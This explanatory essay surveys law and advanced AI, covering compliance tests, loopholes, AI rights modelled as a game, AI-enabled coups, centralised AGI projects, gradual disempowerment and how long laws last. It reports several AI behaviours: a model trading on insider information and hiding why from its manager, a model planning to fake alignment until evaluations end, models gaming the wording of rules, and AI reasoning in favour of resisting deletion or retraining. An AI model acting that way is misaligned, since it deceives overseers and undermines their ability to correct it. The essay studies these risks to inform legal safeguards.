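There is little evidence on whether AI models follow the law while doing another job. Most legal tests of AI measure only whether a model knows the law, for instance by giving it bar exam questions. Kolt and colleagues found a few tests of compliance, mostly limited to particular rules such as the EU's data protection law.

One early experiment did look at behaviour. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now old, but the July breach involved much newer agents and a real victim.

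Kolt describes newer tests of whether agents commit insider trading, write deceptive advertisements or infringe copyright. Telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improved its behaviour. Kolt reports no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Good results may also be misleading, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have unwanted goals and then checked whether it would hide them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model reasoned it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. Compliance tests are therefore much better at finding careless agents than deceptive ones.

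### Will AI find loopholes faster than courts can close them?

An agent can also obey every word of a law and still defeat its purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues put language models in simulated settings governed by real past regulations and gave them a target to maximise. Lawmakers had already found and closed many loopholes in those regulations. The models rediscovered 61.25% of them without being told to look for loopholes, and also found new ones. When the researchers patched the rules, the models kept finding ways around the wording of each patch.

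The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026. It may have read about some of the old loopholes during training, but that would not explain the new ones or its response to the patches. The simulation also leaves out some things that stop people from using loopholes, such as the cost of setting up a scheme and the risk that a judge will recognize it as a scheme.

People have long exploited gaps in rules, and regulators already struggle to keep up. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, so the government tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed another chip, and the government did not require a licence for that one until April 2025.

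AI could make this much worse. If companies' AI finds one useful loophole a month and each takes a year to close, about twelve will be open at any time, whereas there will usually be none if officials can close each one within a week. But officials have to notice a loophole before they can close it. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined telling an AI to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expected some of its tricks to be "beyond human comprehension", so that nobody would realise they were happening.

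One possible remedy is for officials to have the best available AI models search a draft rule for gaps, then fix those gaps before publishing it. A government with better models than the companies it regulates would have an advantage. But companies usually adopt new technology faster than governments do, and they can study a published rule for as long as it is in force.

Lawmakers can also write broader rules. The Biological Weapons Convention bans any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, so a state cannot escape the ban by inventing a new germ. Many tax systems let courts ignore arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Under a similar rule for AI, a judge could treat ten small training runs as one large run if a developer had split them up to stay below a legal limit. But honest developers cannot be sure what such a rule allows. Courts may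 also need months to hear each case, which is too slow if thousands of AI agents produce plausible workarounds.

A stricter remedy is to forbid an activity unless a regulator has approved it. A developer that discovers an unforeseen way to train a dangerous model would then still need permission to use that method. This is the safest approach where a single loophole could be disastrous, and a society can apply it to the largest training runs. But it would be intolerable for most of the law, because people would need permission for every contract or tax return.

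Legal alignment offers a different remedy. Kolt suggests that an agent with Hart's internal point of view might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, and would not look for loopholes. But nobody knows how to instil this attitude reliably, and an agent may learn to imitate it in tests.

### What happens when AI uses and writes the law?

Kolt argues that highly capable AI agents will be subject to law, use it and help to make it, and illustrates this with a start-up run largely by agents. One agent gathers market data from websites, which may or may not break the sites' terms of use. In practice the agent is subject to law, even though no court recognises it as a person. If it needs private data, it might buy the data under a contract, and if the seller fails to deliver, it might have reason to sue. Agents cannot sue in their own name today, but they can already hire people through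 websites to act for them.

AI is also beginning to write law. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a measure on water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and the United Arab Emirates has announced plans to use AI for national legislation. Some American judges use AI for legal research and drafting. If AI agents write or enforce rules that apply to themselves, they will have a conflict of interest. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules so that it can trade online. Anthropic has already credited several Claude models with helping to write the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

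Even without a conflict of interest, law made by superintelligent agents could stop working for people. New rules might arrive faster than anyone could read them, or judgments might rest on reasoning that no human understands. A law might require precautions that only an AI could take. Because most agents run on a small number of underlying models, one model's mistake or bias could appear in legislation, court decisions and policing at once.

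Enforcement could change as much as lawmaking. People get away with many minor offences because the police cannot watch everyone, and campaigners sometimes break unjust laws to change them. AI could detect and punish nearly every breach, leaving little room for this kind of protest.

Kolt's account suggests that people could lose control gradually, rather than through the sudden event the sceptic pictures, in which an AI overpowers the state. Courts and parliaments would still operate, but people would no longer understand or direct them. Law-following AI would not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone breaking the law. If AI writes the law, an agent that obeys it may just be obeying other AI systems. Preventing this takes rules about lawmaking itself. For example, a constitution could require that human legislators be able to explain a bill before they vote on it, and that human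 judges hear appeals.

### Could giving AI rights prevent a conflict?

Salib and Goldstein think the best way to prevent a catastrophic conflict between people and AI systems is to give the systems some of the rights that companies have. The systems could then make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. These rights are meant to make peace worth more to both sides than war, and the case for them doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

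The argument starts from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If 40% of a system's goals overlap with its owner's, the owner will want to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The first system can't pursue its own goals after being deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. Other people, including governments, would probably help the owner, so the system has a reason to disempower them too.

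Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Only the relative size of the payoffs matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

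If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

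Threatening the AI with punishment does not help. It already expects humans to shut it down, so a further penalty cannot make its position much worse. This gives the sceptic a second reason to doubt sanctions, because they can fail against an AI with nothing to lose, even if the state could easily punish it.

A right not to be deleted could prevent conflict between humans and an AI, but this depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that right ensures the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys while humans exploit its labour, and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI also has reason to doubt that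 humans will keep their promise, because they would lose a little with every improvement in its treatment.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Without an enforceable contract, each side would be tempted to take what it was owed and give nothing back. A court can enforce a small deal, but it could not enforce a single contract not to attack, because a successful attack might leave no court. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a very large number of ordinary deals, all of which an attack would end.

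By their figures, peace is worth more than a surprise attack if each side expects more than 1,000 future deals. Each deal gives both sides 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, a gain of 2,000.

Peace is still not certain, because each side does better by fighting if it expects the other to attack. An AI that expects 1,500 deals should stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%, but with 10,000 deals that threshold rises to about 95%. A lot of trade can therefore make up for a lack of trust, at least in this simple version of the game.

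### What if AI can win cheaply?

The payoffs are based on the assumption that war harms both sides. If an AI could instead defeat humanity without damaging anything, it would get all 6,000 that the two sides share under peace. Peace would then be better for the AI only if its future trade was worth more than 3,000, which would take more than 1,500 deals instead of 1,000. If billions of deals are possible, as Salib and Goldstein expect, winning without damage makes little difference by itself.

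What matters more is whether the AI needs people after it has won. If it could use captured factories and computers to make most of what people used to sell it, it would keep most of the benefits of trade without the trading partner. Let V be the value of future trade to the AI, and r the share of V that it could provide for itself after winning. Peace is then better for the AI only if

(1 − r) × V > 3,000

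With 10,000 deals, V is 20,000, so the AI stays peaceful if it could replace less than 85% of what people provide. If it could replace everything, no amount of trade would keep it peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. For example, an AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs might be able to inspect a warehouse in six minutes, while a person would need an hour. Six minutes of the AI's time are worth $100, so it would be better off paying the person $30 to do the inspection.

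But comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking what they own. The inspector needs food, land and electricity, and the AI might earn far more than the $70 it saves if it used those resources to run another copy of itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that some systems may be so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Their argument is about moderately powerful systems, roughly as capable as people, which they expect to dominate in the short and medium term. In a takeoff that lasts months, that period could end before a legislature had granted any rights.

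Rights might also bring the dangerous period closer. An AI that earns computing power through contracts can use it to become stronger, and might trade peacefully until it no longer has to. Salib and Goldstein think the rights would do more good than harm. Kolt is more worried, and compares AI with corporations, which gained legal recognition and then used their wealth to shape the law in their favour.

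The rights do have one advantage that does not depend on the exact payoffs. If an AI owned property, a court could fine it for fraud or theft. This would make sanctions useful against an AI that is weaker than the state but currently has nothing to lose.

### Does it matter how misaligned the AI is?

A partially misaligned AI wants some of the wrong things but still shares some human aims or accepts some limits. A completely misaligned one shares none of them and cooperates only when cooperation serves its own ends. How useful each legal approach is depends on which of these people face, and on how powerful the AI is:

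| Approach | Partial misalignment | Complete misalignment, AI about as strong as people | Complete misalignment, AI much stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers before anyone loses control | Useful, since tests can reveal faults | Very useful, but the AI may deceive the testers | The only approach here that can still help |
| Law-following AI and legal alignment | Most useful, since respect for law may survive when other aims go wrong | Useful mainly through outside barriers, such as filters | No use |
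| Closing loopholes | Very useful, since the AI may keep to the wording of a rule | Useful mainly against companies | No use |
| Contract, property and tort rights | Some use, since there is less conflict to prevent | Most useful, if the AI still needs people | No use once the AI can replace people |
| Punishing the AI | Useful if the AI has something to lose | Useful if the AI has something to lose | No use |

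Law-following AI and AI rights therefore suit different dangers. An AI that reliably respects the law does not need wages to keep it from attacking anyone, and paying it would use up resources that people could have had. Rights are worth more if attempts to make AI respect the law have failed but the AI is not yet strong enough to defeat people easily.

A legislature may not know which column describes its situation, because either kind of agent might behave well while it is weak. Good behaviour is therefore a poor reason to relax the rules for developers. It is also hard to decide when to grant AI systems rights, because a weak AI poses no threat that would justify them, and an AI that can already replace people has no reason to honour its contracts.

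## If AI systems stay obedient, can law decide who holds power through them?

If every AI system does what the people in charge of it want, there is no danger of an AI takeover, but a president, general or chief executive could use obedient systems to seize power and keep it. A population could also lose its influence gradually, without anyone plotting against it. Law seems better suited to these dangers than to misalignment, because it already limits what rulers, officers and companies may do to other people.

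### Why coups need so many people

On 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members, some of whom had climbed the fence to get inside, voted to end martial law, and he agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

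Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in a coup. Someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to occupy buildings, technicians to control communications and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If AI can do all these jobs, a very small group, perhaps one person, could carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

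American law also relies on subordinates to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that federal employees who refuse an illegal order have some protection against dismissal, while those who obey may face prosecution under a later president. Neither incentive would apply to an AI agent, which would have no job to lose and could not be imprisoned. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for their official acts, so the threat of prison already falls mostly on the people below them. If AI replaces those people, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

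Abuses would also be harder to discover. Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up, which an AI agent built to protect government secrets would not do. Agents could also finish an illegal operation, such as hacking a rival politician, before a judge could forbid it, and leave no sign of who sent them.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors, each of which calls for a different legal remedy:

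| Risk factor | What it might look like | Legal remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A president replaces military staff with agents that obey only him | Require government AI to refuse illegal orders, and make the legislature approve its most sensitive uses |
| Hidden loyalties | A chief executive trains a model that passes every test and later helps him seize power | Require independent audits of the whole training process, and protect whistleblowers |
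| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves | Require companies to disclose internal models and share capabilities with legislators, courts and rivals |

Hidden loyalties are especially hard to regulate because testing may miss them. A government could test a model on a thousand staged coups, but a model that recognises tests might refuse to help in all of them and still help in a real one. Auditors would learn more from the training data, the code and a log of who changed what, and a statute can require companies to keep those records from the start. Legislators could also make it a crime to install a secret loyalty. This would deter people mainly because the installation probably takes several engineers, each of whom could go to prison for it or report it, so the deterrent would weaken once AI does the engineering.

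Exclusive access can result from a reasonable precaution, such as the limited release the US government requested from a developer in June 2026. Such a release makes misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer outsiders with tools as good as those of the company and the officials it works with. A law could require the developer to give courts, congressional committees and independent auditors access at the same time. These groups are less likely than the general public to misuse a model that is good at hacking, although each new user is another target for thieves.

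### Should Congress approve the government's AI?

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the president should need permission from Congress for the most dangerous uses of AI. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. A statute would forbid AI in them by default. To deploy a system, the president would have to tell Congress how it works, how it performed in tests, who would operate it and what changes he wanted to be free to make later. Congress could add conditions, such as an expiry date, and would then vote on the deployment as an ordinary bill.

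The proposal loosely copies the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate does not vote on every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited harm. But if a single AI system does the work of a whole department, its design may matter at least as much as the choice of department head.

O'Keefe illustrates the danger with a system that combines intelligence, security camera footage, data the government has bought and forms that citizens have filed, such as mortgage applications. The system looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed offences, and a government could use it to pursue its opponents while ignoring offences by its friends. Each case might look legal, since defendants rarely manage to prove that a prosecution was selective. An AI agent that refused to break the law might therefore still take part.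 For this reason, O'Keefe does not rely on law-following AI alone and also wants Congress to judge particular systems.

Congress is slow and divided, as O'Keefe admits. But under a default ban, deadlock would leave human investigators in their jobs, whereas deadlock over most AI bills leaves the technology unregulated. The ban would slow the government down, for example if it needed a new system to stop a terrorist attack. To reduce the delay, O'Keefe would approve narrow AI systems and all testing in advance. He would also give Congress its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and the minority.

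The first statute would be the hardest to pass, because a president would have to sign a limit on his own power or Congress would have to override his veto. It would also be hard to enforce. O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for officials and suppliers who deliberately break the ban, but the Justice Department answers to the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. Private lawsuits would help, since a president cannot pardon the damages a company owes to people it has injured. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question whether citizens should be able to claim damages when the federal government uses AI to violate their rights.

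Some states have begun to restrict their own governments' use of AI, though these restrictions do not restrain a president. Texas, for instance, has forbidden state and local agencies to use AI for "social scoring" to grant or deny benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?*.

### Who would enforce the law against a ruler?

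A law restrains a ruler only as long as someone is able and willing to enforce it. US federal judges have no troops, so when somebody defies a court, they rely on the US Marshals, who are part of the Justice Department. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and police could ignore a judgment, a subpoena or a lost election.

One reply is to build refusal into AI systems before they replace people. The Institute for Law & AI's workshop proceedings describe law-following AI as a way to prevent lawless government action. If AI agents refuse to arrest opposition politicians, no court has to find someone willing to free those politicians. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether engineers could design government agents to comply automatically with court orders or to report abuses to Congress.

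AI refusal could work better than human refusal in some ways, since nobody can bribe an AI agent or threaten its family. But copies of one model share the same faults, so a plotter who corrupts the model gets the whole workforce. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. That figure is too low, because soldiers take their cue from one another and real coups often succeed. Now suppose copies of one AI model do all 1,000 jobs, and there is a 90% chance that its training makes it refuse. The plotter then has a 10% chance of meeting no resistance, even though each copy is far more likely to refuse than each person was to expose the coup.

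Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a coup needed three separately trained models, each with a 10% chance of cooperating, the chance that all three would cooperate is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But a government can pressure suppliers. In a dispute over issues including the use of language models in lethal autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction, which protects it while the case continues. A law that requires several suppliers would also have to stop the government from dropping those that refuse its demands.

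The law's influence also depends on who can change the models. A ruler who controls the weights can keep retraining an agent until it stops refusing. A statute could forbid retraining a military model without the consent of, say, a judge and someone chosen by the opposition. That safeguard would still depend on a few people being willing to refuse, and a ruler may find them easier to threaten than an army.

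A ruler may also be able to change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 3* objects that an AI built to obey the law would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. Designers could tell agents to put basic constitutional rights above any ordinary statute, but somebody would have to decide which statutes violate those rights, and a ruler could try to appoint that person. Legal duties built into AI therefore seem more likely to stop a sudden coup, which obviously breaks the law, than a leader who wins an election, rewrites the statutes and replaces the judges.

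### What if there is only one national project?

These safeguards would be tested most if the United States moved development of the most advanced AI into one government project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. She notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president claim so much computing power that private companies could no longer train leading models, even without being formally nationalised, though lawyers dispute how far the Act would go in practice.

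Her most important legal safeguard is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The board could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. Specialised auditors would check how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could file a formal dissent anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it. She would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing law for some contractors sets a higher threshold, a "substantial and specific danger".

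For emergencies, she suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel would help if a model tried to escape, but much less if the president were the danger. Her scheme would send reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's auditors and risk team. She does want the project to plan for internal power grabs, and Congress could support those plans by requiring the same reports to go to a bipartisan committee.

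Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that rules inside a single project would hold. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying newspapers. But a government could reverse these arrangements, because they would be policy choices. Competing companies, by contrast, sell their best systems and look for faults in each other's because their survival depends on it.

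### When safety measures concentrate power

A single project might make an AI takeover less likely, because its engineers would not have to race American rivals and it could probably protect its models better from thieves. But it would also make a coup easier. Nobody outside the project would have comparable systems, fewer independent experts could discover a secret loyalty, and the developer and the government would no longer be separate centres of power.

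Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it says the question is very unclear. It expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models, which would cancel much of the benefit. Regulation could also reduce racing between American companies without merging them.

Legal details could determine whether centralising AI development is safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with several companies the chance of an AI takeover is 20% and the chance of a coup is 4%, while with a single project they are 14% and 12%. If only one of the two disasters can happen, centralising raises the total risk from 24% to 26%. But if a strong board and outside auditors remove half of the added coup risk, the single project's total falls to 14% + 8% = 22%, making it the safer choice. A legislature has to choose before it knows whether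 AI will stay obedient. If it knew that AI would, it would have no takeover risk to reduce and so much less reason to centralise.

Several countries could run a project together, so that no single president controlled it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours this, but also lists concentration and abuse of power among the risks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first such project might turn into a world government, and therefore favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares, under an explicitly temporary agreement. A treaty can easily include an expiry date, but it is much less clear who could make the members honour it once they jointly controlled the most powerful technology in the world, unless other countries still had chips and models of their own.

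Licensing and strict secrecy about research can create the same conflict. Other measures reduce both dangers. Independent audits can reveal a misaligned model as well as one with a hidden loyalty. The AI Futures Project's proposed delay on using new models for AI research might also reduce both, by making it harder for a developer to pull further ahead in private. A legislature that cannot tell which danger is greater should start with measures that reduce both.

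A lead over rival developers matters more in a fast takeoff. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. If capability doubles every year, its systems are about 19% more capable than its rival's, but if capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. A fast takeoff therefore makes exclusive access much more dangerous and leaves little time to pass a law about it. It also weakens Forethought's case against centralising, since one company might end up dominant anyway, and the checks inside that company would then matter more than the number of its rivals. A slow takeoff leaves time for competitors to catch up and for legislators to watch what governments do with AI, but it also leaves time for AI to gradually replace officials and workers until institutions have little need for people.

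### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this replacement could leave people powerless even if nobody seized control. Governments and companies respond to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need disappears as AI does more of this work. Each decision to replace people may be sensible on its own, and a firm or country that holds back may lose out to one that does not.

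They compare the result with states that depend on oil revenue. A ruler who sells oil can pay the army and the elite without asking ordinary citizens for much, and so has less reason to listen to them. Norway is an encouraging exception, with large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

The law could look much the same throughout this process. In 2024, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, so a government that ruined its workers would soon run short of money. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, citizens would still have the right to vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them or taking that right away.

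Labour law would weaken in a similar way. A statute can protect the right to strike, but a strike doesn't stop work that AI can do instead. The law may also speed up the replacement of workers, because employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such duties for AI. A legislature could tax human and AI labour more evenly while workers still have the votes and bargaining power to demand it.

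The many people who now enforce the law can use their judgement. A police officer may let a protester go, and a jury may refuse to convict. AI could apply the rules without such exceptions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to help governments predict and stop unrest before it puts any pressure on them. They share Kolt's worry that people will stop understanding the law, and suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and security forces so that people can notice these changes.

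Law could slow this process by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. Restricting ownership conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan to keep the peace by giving AI systems property. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading a rule when it costs them more income, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

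### Sharing the money

Redistribution would keep people fed, but it may not preserve their political power. If citizens live on payments from the state, leverage shifts from them to the state, which could threaten to cut the payments of anyone who protests.

Under the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Suppose it promised half of any annual profits above 1% of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, and a company with profits of $3.2 trillion would owe $1 trillion that year. A company might agree to this today because it will probably never have to pay.

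If the company did owe money under the clause, a court would have to enforce the contract against one of the most powerful organisations in the world, which might offer the government a share of the money not to enforce it. The clause would be more credible if the company had to hand over shares at the start, since the recipients would then own part of it before it became so powerful. Even ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

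### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like this one describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but not how people might notice and push back. He also expects people to act on their beliefs about AI before it has its full effect, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Conflict over AI could therefore begin well before AI has made anyone powerless, and it might slow, redirect or reverse the change.

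The more than 40 ballot measures that American voters passed against data centres in 2026 give Jedlička's objection some support. People acted while they still had jobs and paid most of the taxes, before AI replaced them. But resistance works because companies and governments need something from the people who resist, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how that need could fade. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years. Citizens who want a legal right to share in AI's profits, or a ban on AI police that answer to one person, have the best chance of getting it while a strike or a refusal to obey would still hurt companies and governments.

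## Could a law made now still matter centuries later?

A legal right that citizens win today will help their distant descendants only if it lasts or prevents something irreversible. Few laws last for centuries. England's Treason Act of 1351 is still in force, but nearly all the other laws of its time are gone. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, answers a common objection to long-term planning, that the effects of almost any action eventually "wash out".

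### How long do laws last now?

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. He collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and traced which were in force decades later. The result of such a close vote is largely luck, so the winning and losing proposals should otherwise be alike, and any later difference between them probably comes from the vote itself. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

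Among narrowly decided policies, passing raised the chance of being law a century later by about 40 percentage points, from just under 40% to just under 80%. The gap narrowed mostly in the early decades, as supporters of failed proposals tried again and won. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found similar persistence in local votes on preserving land. Municipalities where a measure barely failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than those where one barely passed.

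Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Voters and politicians argue about a ballot question for one election season and then move on, whether it passes or fails. He found no evidence that voters come to like a policy by living under it.

AI laws may not last as long as the policies in the study. Policies that attracted more interest after the vote were less persistent, and public interest in AI is growing. Persistence also seems weaker where legislators can bargain over a measure's strength. Bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a milder form, much as California's SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047. The states in the study were also under the same federal constitution throughout, but a law made just before transformative AI might not remain under one constitution.

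In one respect, though, the study understates the value of passing an AI law early. If a proposal fails but passes twenty years later, the study then counts it the same as one that passed the first time. But if the decisive period for AI falls within those twenty years, the later law would come too late to do what the earlier one could have done.

National constitutions do not last as long as these state policies. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) studied 792 constitutions from 1789 to 2006 and estimated that half are gone by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. Their later *The Endurance of National Constitutions* put the median lifespan at 19 years. In their account, the main threat is a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows, often during a war or other crisis. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election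 in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937.

Rules can outlive the constitution they came from. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of new constitutions and the ones they replaced, and found a correlation of 0.53, which suggests that much carries over. Ordinary law can be even more durable. France's Civil Code of 1804, though much rewritten, has outlasted two empires, two monarchies and three republics.

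### How much is left after 500 years?

If a law has the same chance h of repeal every year, the chance that it is still in force after t years is

(1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of repeal | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (half gone in 18 years, as with constitutions) | 46% | 2% | About 4 in a billion |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.2% (roughly the rate for state policies that barely passed) | 96% | 82% | 37% |
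| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

If a law has the same effect in every year it is in force, these percentages are also the expected share of its effect that remains. They are upper limits, because somebody might have passed the same law later anyway.

A constant rate is a simplification. At 3.8% a year, only 14% of constitutions would reach fifty, not 19%. Old constitutions also seem safer than young ones. According to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 around age fifteen and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. (Those rates would let half of all constitutions live at least 25 years, so they do not quite match the 18-year estimate.)

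Over 500 years, small differences in the rate matter enormously. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a law will always face a 1% yearly risk of repeal, and a 10% chance that AI will soon cut the risk to 0.01%. The chance that the law is in force after 500 years is

0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 10%

Nearly all of that comes from the less likely case. Averaging the two rates first would give about 1%, which is ten times too low. So the long-term value of a law that has to survive depends mostly on how likely AI is to make laws last.

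### How could AI make a rule last?

Laws decay partly because the people who made them die. They cannot choose their successors' values, and they cannot build institutions that will reliably do what they wanted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove these limits. As MacAskill summarises the argument, a government that dominated the world could preserve a constitution indefinitely in four steps:

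1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It makes all military and police AI obey the constitution, consult the constitutional AI in disputes, and stop anyone from building AI forces that would disobey.
3. It stores copies of the constitutional AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that AI systems which have learned new things still have the same goals.

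Judges have never been able to do anything like the fourth step. Americans still argue about what James Madison meant, but under this scheme they could bring him back and ask him. Two countries could use the same scheme to bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI well enough to confirm that it would enforce the treaty.

MacAskill adds other ways values could last. A ruler who lived forever, whether through medicine or as a digital copy, would need no successor. A government that designed its AI citizens could choose their values so none of them would want to rebel. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs, which would let a zealot ensure that no evidence could change his faith.

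None of this has to be permanent from the start. A government that secures ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, a law made now might only have to survive by ordinary means until AI takes over enforcing it. He suggests that the American founders may already have achieved something like this. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States builds superintelligence first and AI-enforced institutions adopt those values.

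### What could still undo it?

A country that sticks to old rules may lose to one that adapts. The argument that a law made now could still matter centuries later therefore holds only if one power dominates the world, or if defence becomes so much easier than attack that no country can conquer another. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into dominance, which is plausible in a fast takeoff but less so in a slow one. Castles and trenches also made defence easier, until attackers found ways to overcome them.

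Rules can also drift as circumstances change. Reloading the original AI would reveal whether its successors' goals had changed, but it would not show how an old rule applies to a new world. Elkins and colleagues point out that 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution covered railways and telegraphs. An AI trained in 1871 could know exactly what its drafters thought about telegraphs and still have to guess what they would have wanted for the internet. The first step also assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which would require solving the alignment problem.

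Revolt is a greater threat to a law's survival in the next few decades, while rulers still need people's work and cooperation. The threat looks weaker over centuries, because AI soldiers would not join a revolt and citizens could be designed not to want one.

Outside shocks may be the biggest problem for a law made now. Coups and defeat in war both make a constitution more likely to fall. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most natural disasters, and new technology to stop disrupting governments once there is almost nothing left to discover. But takeoff would first squeeze many inventions into a short time. Suppose a law faces a 20% yearly risk of repeal during ten turbulent years, and 0.01% a year afterward. It has an 11% chance of surviving the ten years and a 10% chance of still being in force after 500, so almost all the risk comes in the first ten years.

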